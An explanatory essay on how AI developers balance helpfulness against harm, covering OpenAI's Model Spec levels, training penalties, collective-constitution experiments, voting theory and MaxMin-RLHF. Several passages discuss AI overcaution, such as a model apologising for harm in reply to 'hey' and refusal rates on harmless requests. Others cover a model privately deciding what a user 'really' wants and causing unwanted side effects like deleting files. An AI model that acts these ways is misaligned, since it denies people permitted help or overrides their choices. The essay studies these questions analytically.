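OpenAI attaches a level to each principle in its Model Spec. When faithfulness to human intent conflicts with harm minimisation, the result depends on the levels of the particular rules involved. Faithfulness therefore doesn't always take priority, although Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling it "the foundation".

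In two examples from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the hard safety rules override a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted, meaning insulted for fun, overrides the default against abuse. The October revision added a root rule that the model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or shut it down, even if it is confident that they are wrong.

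Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. This probably still holds, since Mowshowitz's comparison showed little change in the hierarchy. Inaction isn't a neutral way to break a tie, because it can also cause harm.

Unlike a trade-off weight, which lets a sufficiently useful answer make up for any amount of harm, this kind of ranking allows no exception to a root rule, however useful the answer would be. At the lower levels, people can change the outcome by giving an instruction, without anyone calculating how much help or harm is at stake.

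The level of a rule therefore matters as much as its content. Suppose a rule limits the model to the partial lock-picking answer. If the rule were a user-level default, the person locked out could get full instructions by asking for them. At developer level, a college for locksmiths could allow full instructions for all its students, but a user of an ordinary chatbot couldn't get them just by asking. At root level, only OpenAI could allow them, by changing the Spec.

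OpenAI wants to place as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. In the 2025 version, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. The company also gives businesses wide latitude, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules will lose customers. Competition may discourage needless refusals, but it does less to discourage permissive settings, because the people harmed may not be customers. For example, a burglary victim may never have used the app that taught the burglar how to open the lock.

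### What the guidance leaves to judgement

OpenAI made the October changes because models take increasingly consequential actions and so need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI presents the five values as a way to handle tensions between an individual's interests and society's, and between an immediate instruction and a longer-term goal.

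In one new example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding. Going straight to the order would violate the Spec by ignoring the earlier request, and refusing outright would violate it by giving that request too much weight. In this case the user sets the balance, just before the model acts on it.

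More generally, the model may point out consequences the user might regret, such as those of sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism "or worse". When a request conflicts with the user's stated wish to learn a skill, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing over the task and working on it together.

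A model has to do more weighing when its actions could have unintended side effects, such as deleting files while tidying a computer. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI listed considerations such as avoiding irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises, which the model should balance against finishing a task quickly and well. It gave no formula for combining them.

In October, OpenAI moved the main principle on side effects from root level to user level. Side effects that burden the user far more than the request implies, or that affect other people beyond what social norms accept, now require explicit and specific permission. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but reports an AI model's assessment that it changes nothing in practice because of what users could already do.

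Guidance in areas like these relies largely on examples, and Mowshowitz thinks many of the new ones are too easy. In those examples, several considerations all favour the same answer, so neither a person nor a model can learn from them what to do in a difficult case. If he is right, how a model makes the hardest trade-offs depends heavily on whatever else it learned in training.

Anthropic's constitution relies more on the model's character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. The constitution includes strategies for resolving conflicts, which makes it very different from Anthropic's 2022 method of drawing one principle at random for each comparison.

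Relying on character makes a model harder for outsiders to assess. They can check fairly easily whether a model broke a ranked rule, but they will find it much harder to establish whether it showed good judgement, or to predict from a description of good character how much it will explain about locks.

### What the published text doesn't reveal

Outsiders can follow the Model Spec closely because OpenAI has placed it in the public domain and keeps a change log online. The October text was the eighth version since May 2024. It came ten weeks after a revision that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should interact with teenagers and handle false premises. OpenAI has also published a set of test scenarios for checking models against the text.

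The training behind the text is much less visible. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behaviour the company wants but leaves out details such as the exact training recipe and some internal policy distinctions. The company considers this sensible because those details may change while the desired behaviour stays the same.

But training details can change the trade-off even when the written rule stays the same. Suppose a company's rule is "be as helpful as you can without giving unsafe answers", and training subtracts a penalty whenever a grader labels an answer unsafe. With the original harm scores, the grader labels the full lock-picking answer unsafe 98% of the time, the partial answer 27% and the refusal 5%. The table shows the average reward for each answer, starting from helpfulness scores of 10, 6 and 1.

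| Penalty for an unsafe answer | Full | Partial | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **7.1** | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 | **3.3** | 0.5 |
| 30 | −19.5 | −2.1 | **−0.4** |

The three penalties produce three different models, but the company could publish the same one-sentence rule for all of them, so someone who read only the rule couldn't tell which model they were using.

OpenAI has disclosed some of how it set the trade-off for one model, GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues reported that training maximised the product of safety and helpfulness scores. Newer models may be trained with different rewards. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has been exploring new training methods to teach the core values and will share results in future updates.

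The model that reads the guidance also affects the result. OpenAI used a reasoning model to rank answers according to the Spec, but cautioned that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so different models may rank the same answers differently. OpenAI's model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Earlier annotators' judgements can therefore still affect how a model interprets a rule, even after the company rewrites it.

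The models also don't fully follow the Spec. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Training can accidentally teach something inconsistent with the Spec, or teach the right answers for reasons that fail in new situations. It also can't cover every situation users bring.

OpenAI can add system messages to a conversation. The 2025 Spec acknowledges that businesses may be unaware of these messages, and that users may not see them or the business's own instructions. OpenAI has publicly committed not to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but users have no direct way to check this.

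### Early settings and late ones

Setting the trade-off early makes it easier to hold someone responsible for it. If a company trains a policy with one trade-off weight, it can record who approved the weight, test the finished model and give everyone the same version. The same trade-off then applies to any two people who send the same request, although randomness may make their answers differ.

OpenAI makes a related argument for writing detailed rules in advance. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate which content a model should refuse, and the model would decide for itself. A more intelligent model wouldn't solve this, because people disagree about values even when they agree on the facts. Like a stated harm limit, published rules also make changes easy to notice. Anyone could see that the rule on side effects had moved from root to user level,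 but not that an unpublished penalty had changed from 10 to 30.

However, early decisions are only as accountable as the process behind them. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from many departments approves the final version. This involves more people than a single engineer choosing a weight, but everyone who decides works for the company that sells the model.

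The main disadvantage of setting the trade-off early is that mistakes take longer to correct. When Bai and colleagues found that their models refused too often, they had to change the mix of prompts and train again. An operator who can adjust a mixing coefficient could try a different balance the same day.

People who set the balance after training can also use information that nobody has during training. The college for locksmiths knows who its students are, and the user knows whether the lava cake is a deliberate exception. But only some of this information is reliable. A business can check a student's enrolment, while a chatbot usually can't check a stranger's claim that the front door is theirs. Access that lets people correct the balance quickly also lets them turn it towards harm.

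When a model uses its judgement to make the trade-off, the balance is largely set during training, which shapes how the model weighs the facts of a later request. A user who dislikes the result can change it with an instruction if it comes from a default. If it comes from how the model interprets a root rule, the company will usually have to retrain the model, as it would to change a fixed weight.

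A bad answer is also harder to trace when the trade-off is set late. With a fixed weight, an investigator mainly needs to know which version of the model gave the answer. They may need more if the model follows written guidance, including the version of the Spec it learned from, any system message, the business's instructions and the user's stored memories. Each of the people involved can plausibly say that someone else allowed the answer.

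It seems reasonable to fix limits early when they protect people outside the conversation, and to let users decide matters that mostly affect themselves. OpenAI's approach is broadly similar. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. The new rule on side effects fits this less well, because a user can apparently permit effects that fall on someone else, though root rules still apply.

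The lock-picking request raises the same problem, because the person asking gets the benefit and a neighbour may bear the risk. For such requests, a company could set the range of acceptable answers before release, let businesses that have verified their users choose within it, and record which setting applied to each answer. But an honest tenant using an ordinary chatbot would get the more cautious answer.

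## Could the people affected choose the setting?

The people a model affects could choose some of its settings, but the best-known public exercises have asked participants about principles or sample answers, not about how much harm to accept in return for more help. A vote can work well for a single harm limit but can fail when there are several. Letting each user choose makes sense mainly when the user also bears the harm.

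### What agreement on principles leaves open

Even if everyone agrees that a model should be helpful and avoid harm, someone still has to decide whether a person who lost their door key gets the full answer or the partial one. Agreement on a broad principle leaves more of these decisions open than agreement on a detailed one. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained a model on roughly the single principle "do what's best for humanity". Workers judged it almost as harmless as a model trained on more detailed principles, but the researchers warn that such a short constitution leaves important moral questions to "an opaque AI model". The public could therefore adopt that principle unanimously and still have no say over what the model explains about locks.

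The designs differ in what the public would vote on. Few people could predict the effect of a 57% share of harmlessness comparisons, and they couldn't interpret a trade-off weight without knowing the scales of the two scores. Ranked answers, as in Rule Based Rewards, are easier to discuss. With a harm limit, people would vote on a number and on the list of harms that determines what the number means. With an adjustable model, they could try several balances before choosing one.

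### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but everyone had to have some familiarity with generative AI. On Polis, an online discussion platform, participants submitted 1,127 statements and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's, casting 38,252 votes in total. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

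Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the product of its support in the two groups:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, which is equivalent to roughly 85% support in both groups. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller would score only 0.57 and fail, even though about 83% of all voters would have agreed with it.

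*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. This criticism is only partly fair, because the smaller group could block a statement that most people supported, but people in the minority within both groups had no such protection. The researchers, rather than the participants, chose the cut-off. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and kept the same number of public statements, taking the highest-scoring ones.

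They also merged similar statements by hand so that an idea wouldn't gain influence just because many people had submitted it. If thirty people had written versions of "avoid harm" and three had written versions of "answer the question", each idea would have become one principle. Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, acknowledges that keeping duplicates might have better preserved majority opinion and that the team wasn't sure it had chosen well.

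The consensus rule removed some open conflicts. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers dropped both because neither had enough support in both groups. But a statement that ranks two values is the kind that could settle a conflict. Popular principles without a ranking can pass easily and then conflict on a particular request.

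The team trained two small models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Early versions of both replied to "hey" by apologising for harmful behaviour, because harmlessness data dominated the preference model. Staff fixed this by reducing the loss weight on that data, guided by human evaluations. The weight directly affected the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but participants never voted on it. Huang and colleagues say they left trade-offs between principles "up to the model", but staff also made part of that decision when they adjusted the loss weight.

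Anthropic reports that the weighting mattered much more than its team expected. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that a tenfold change in a similar weight barely affected a large preference model's accuracy. Accuracy on test pairs may therefore be a poor guide to how the trained policy will behave.

Raters found little difference between the finished models. Their helpfulness scores were 6 and 8 Elo points, a difference well within the margin of error. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution led by 22 points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. This lead was only just significant according to the research paper, but not significant according to the blog post. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also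 used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have applied to those prompts.

### Asking about particular answers

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts. To rank the answers, a person has to weigh caution against usefulness, at least for that request. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec and turned some disagreements into proposed changes to the spec, which internal reviewers adopted, postponed or rejected. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, so someone could support allowing erotica, for example, without considering children's safety.

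The same participants also rated specific criteria for the answers, from −10 for something the model should avoid to +10 for something it should do. These ratings, published in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), come closer than a list of principles to letting the public choose trade-off weights. In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. People had to say how much each criterion mattered, including warning about the legal risks, keeping a neutral tone and stating a clear moral objection.

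In the full version of the dataset, each criterion that an answer meets adds points to its score, equal to the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average of 8 from 16 people adds 16 points, while the same rating from one person adds 8. The shorter version keeps at most four highly rated criteria per prompt and leaves out any that conflict. The remaining criteria count equally, so the public's ratings affect which criteria are kept but no longer determine how to trade one off against another.

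The researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers. With either version, people preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores were therefore only modestly good at predicting one person's choice, but they agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs. They were used only to compare existing models, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model to maximise them.

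### One limit and five voters

A single harm limit suits a vote because people only have to choose one number, and the model is then trained to meet it. Suppose five people are choosing how many unsafe answers a model may give per 1,000 risky prompts. Their preferred limits are 1, 3, 5, 10 and 50, and each person likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite, whether higher or lower. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

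Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, showed in 1948 that the middle voter's choice then beats every alternative. Here that choice is 5. The voters who want 1, 3 and 5 would vote against any higher limit, and the voters who want 5, 10 and 50 would vote against any lower one.

The median also gives people little reason to exaggerate. If the voter who wants 50 asks for 500 instead, the average of the five requests rises from 13.8 to 103.8, but the median stays at 5. However, the median doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake. The voters who want 1 and 3 might live on a street with frequent burglaries, but their votes would count the same as everyone else's.

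Some people's preferences may have two peaks. A business might prefer a loose limit, then a strict one, and like a moderate one least because customers can't predict what the model will refuse. With enough voters like that, majority votes can form a cycle, where loose beats strict, strict beats moderate, and moderate beats loose, even when there is only one limit to set.

### Two limits and no stable winner

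A developer might set separate limits for answers about security and answers about medicine. Suppose Ana wants both limits at 0, Ben wants 10 for security and 0 for medicine, and Cara wants 0 for security and 10 for medicine. Each prefers whichever pair of limits is closest to their own, measured as a straight-line distance on a chart:

| Security limit, medicine limit | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Cara's distance |
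|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5, 5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 11.2 |

The security and medicine limits both start at 0. Ben and Cara vote to raise both to 5. Ana and Ben then vote to lower the medicine limit to 0. Finally, Ana and Cara vote to lower the security limit to 0, which returns the group to where it started. Every vote passes by two to one, and every voter is consistent throughout.

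When people vote on several limits at once, there is usually no stable majority choice. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a stable choice generally requires the voters who would prefer something else to form pairs that want to move in exactly opposite directions from it. A small change in one person's views can upset that balance. In 1976, Richard McKelvey showed that when no stable choice exists, a series of majority votes can lead to almost any outcome. Whoever decides the order of the votes, probably the developer in the case of a chatbot, could therefore steer the result, provided they know what people want and people vote sincerely.

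Voting on each limit separately stops the circling. The medians in this example are 0 and 0, so the vote would settle there, although Ben and Cara would both prefer 5 and 5. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a related scheme in which people vote on each request separately. They prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences if everyone's preferences are weighted sums of known features of the answers. The developer still has considerable power because it decides how to divide the questions.

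### Can people judge a number?

A limit of five unsafe answers per 1,000 is easier to understand than a limit of −3 on average cost. Voters would still need to know what counts as unsafe and how many harmless requests the model would refuse to meet that limit. Showing voters sample answers avoids this problem but creates another.

Flanigan and Si point out that some priorities apply to a whole rule rather than to single cases. Someone may want any harm to be spread fairly between groups, so what they want in one case depends on what happens in the others. The researchers prove that comparing answers case by case can miss such priorities completely. A harm limit also applies to the whole rule. Someone who accepts five unsafe answers per 1,000 might still vote against each of the five in a comparison.

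A better question would probably combine the two, by showing people finished models with their measured error rates and a range of sample answers. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, study a version of this in which people only say yes or no to a concrete proposal. In their example, a developer has a strict chatbot and a lenient one and sends each conversation to one of them at random:

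| Conversations sent to the strict version | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2% | 12% |
| 87.5% | 0.3% | 10.75% |
| Two thirds | 0.47% | 8.7% |
| None | 1% | 2% |

A safety team accepts at most 0.5% harmful replies and a hospital accepts at most 9% refusals, so both accept the two-thirds mixture. If a regulator then demands at most 0.3% harmful replies, no mixture satisfies all three. Teh and Goldberg look for the option that the fewest parties reject, because otherwise one demanding party could rule out every option. However, their method treats missing a limit slightly the same as missing it badly.

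They also show that which people the developer consults matters more than how sophisticated its method is. With a random sample, the number of people needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the population. If the developer always consults the same teams and large customers, there may be no guarantee for anyone else.

Even randomly selected people need time to learn about technical questions. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI representatives that discuss policy on people's behalf. The 746 participants considered them useful and fair, but most preferred to take part themselves. An agent also had more influence when its instructions made it wordier or less cooperative, so people who are good at writing instructions could gain a larger say.

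### Protecting the group that does worst

Majority voting can leave the same people on the losing side every time. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training a model for whichever group it currently serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. To find the groups, a program starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps. During reinforcement learning, each step improves the policy for the group with the lowest score.

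The researchers call their case against a single reward an impossibility result. They compare how well a group does under a model trained on everyone's pooled feedback with how well it would do under a model trained for that group alone. Under their assumptions, including a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, the loss has a minimum size:

$$\text{loss}_u \;\ge\; k\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)$$

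Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $k$ combines the constants. Cutting a group's share from 50% to 10% raises the minimum loss by 80%. The name is a slight overstatement, because no single policy can be ideal for two groups that want different things. MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single policy, but it changes who bears the loss.

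Pooling does fail small groups badly. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate users with two opposing sets of preferences and trained one reward model on all of them:

| Larger group to smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the larger group outnumbered the smaller one 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Policies trained on that mix beat the starting model only about 45% of the time by the smaller group's standards, compared with 56 to 60% for MaxMin-RLHF. However, the researchers seem to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on an even mix of users. It did only 2 to 8 percentage points better for the smaller group than a single reward trained on an even mix, in a test of 50 prompts.

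The main objection is that a very small group can end up deciding for everyone. Suppose three groups score the lock-picking answers as follows, and the model must always give the same one:

| Group | Share of people | Full | Partial | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 79% | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Cautious | 20% | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Very cautious | 1% | 0 | 0.5 | 9 |

The full answer has the highest average score, 8.1. Without the last group, protecting the worst-off means choosing the partial answer, which both other groups score 6 or higher. With the last group included, the refusal wins because its lowest score is 1, compared with 0 and 0.5 for the other two answers, even though 99% of people prefer the partial answer to the refusal.

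The result also depends on where each group's scoring scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 6 to all of the very cautious group's scores doesn't change its preferences, but it makes the partial answer win again. An ordinary preference model doesn't determine where the scale starts, so a developer has to decide what makes one group worse off than another before it can protect the worst-off.

A welfare floor limits a small group's power. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average welfare while keeping everyone above the floor, which could be the welfare they would get from a model that chose between answers at random. Anyone who would fall below the floor gets extra weight, much as a multiplier adds weight to harm. Setting the floor as high as possible is the special case that protects the worst-off as much as possible.

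The researchers calculated the effects using chatbot comparisons from 2,387 people. Maximising average welfare left some people worse off than random choice would, and so did ordinary RLHF. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered the average, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences reduced everyone else's welfare. A lower floor reduces that loss, but the researchers leave open who should decide how low to set it.

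### Letting each user choose

If people want different balances, a developer could let each user set their own instead of holding a vote. This works well when the user gets the benefit and bears the risk. For example, one seriously ill patient may want blunt survival figures while another may want to hear about treatment first, and a majority has little reason to choose for either of them.

The lock-picking request is different, because much of the extra harm from a full answer may fall on neighbours. A user who considers only their own interests will choose the full answer, and the neighbours can't prevent this by changing their own settings.

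Some harms appear only when many people make the same choice. OpenAI gives the example of large-scale political persuasion aimed at particular groups. One persuasive message may look harmless to the person who asked for it, so surveys of individual preferences can miss the combined effect of thousands of them.

A sensible approach is to let people choose freely within a shared limit on harm to others. The limit would apply to each answer, so that cautious users' safe answers couldn't offset other people's harmful ones. Users could still adjust tone, detail and risks to themselves. Voting suits this arrangement fairly well, because taking personal matters out of the vote leaves fewer questions on which majorities could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

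People would still disagree about which harms belong to the user alone. Someone who asks how to fast for two weeks mainly risks their own health, but they may be fourteen or have an eating disorder that affects their choice. A vote on the shared limit would have to include people who never use the model, since they bear some of the harm, but the Collective Constitutional AI sample left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI.
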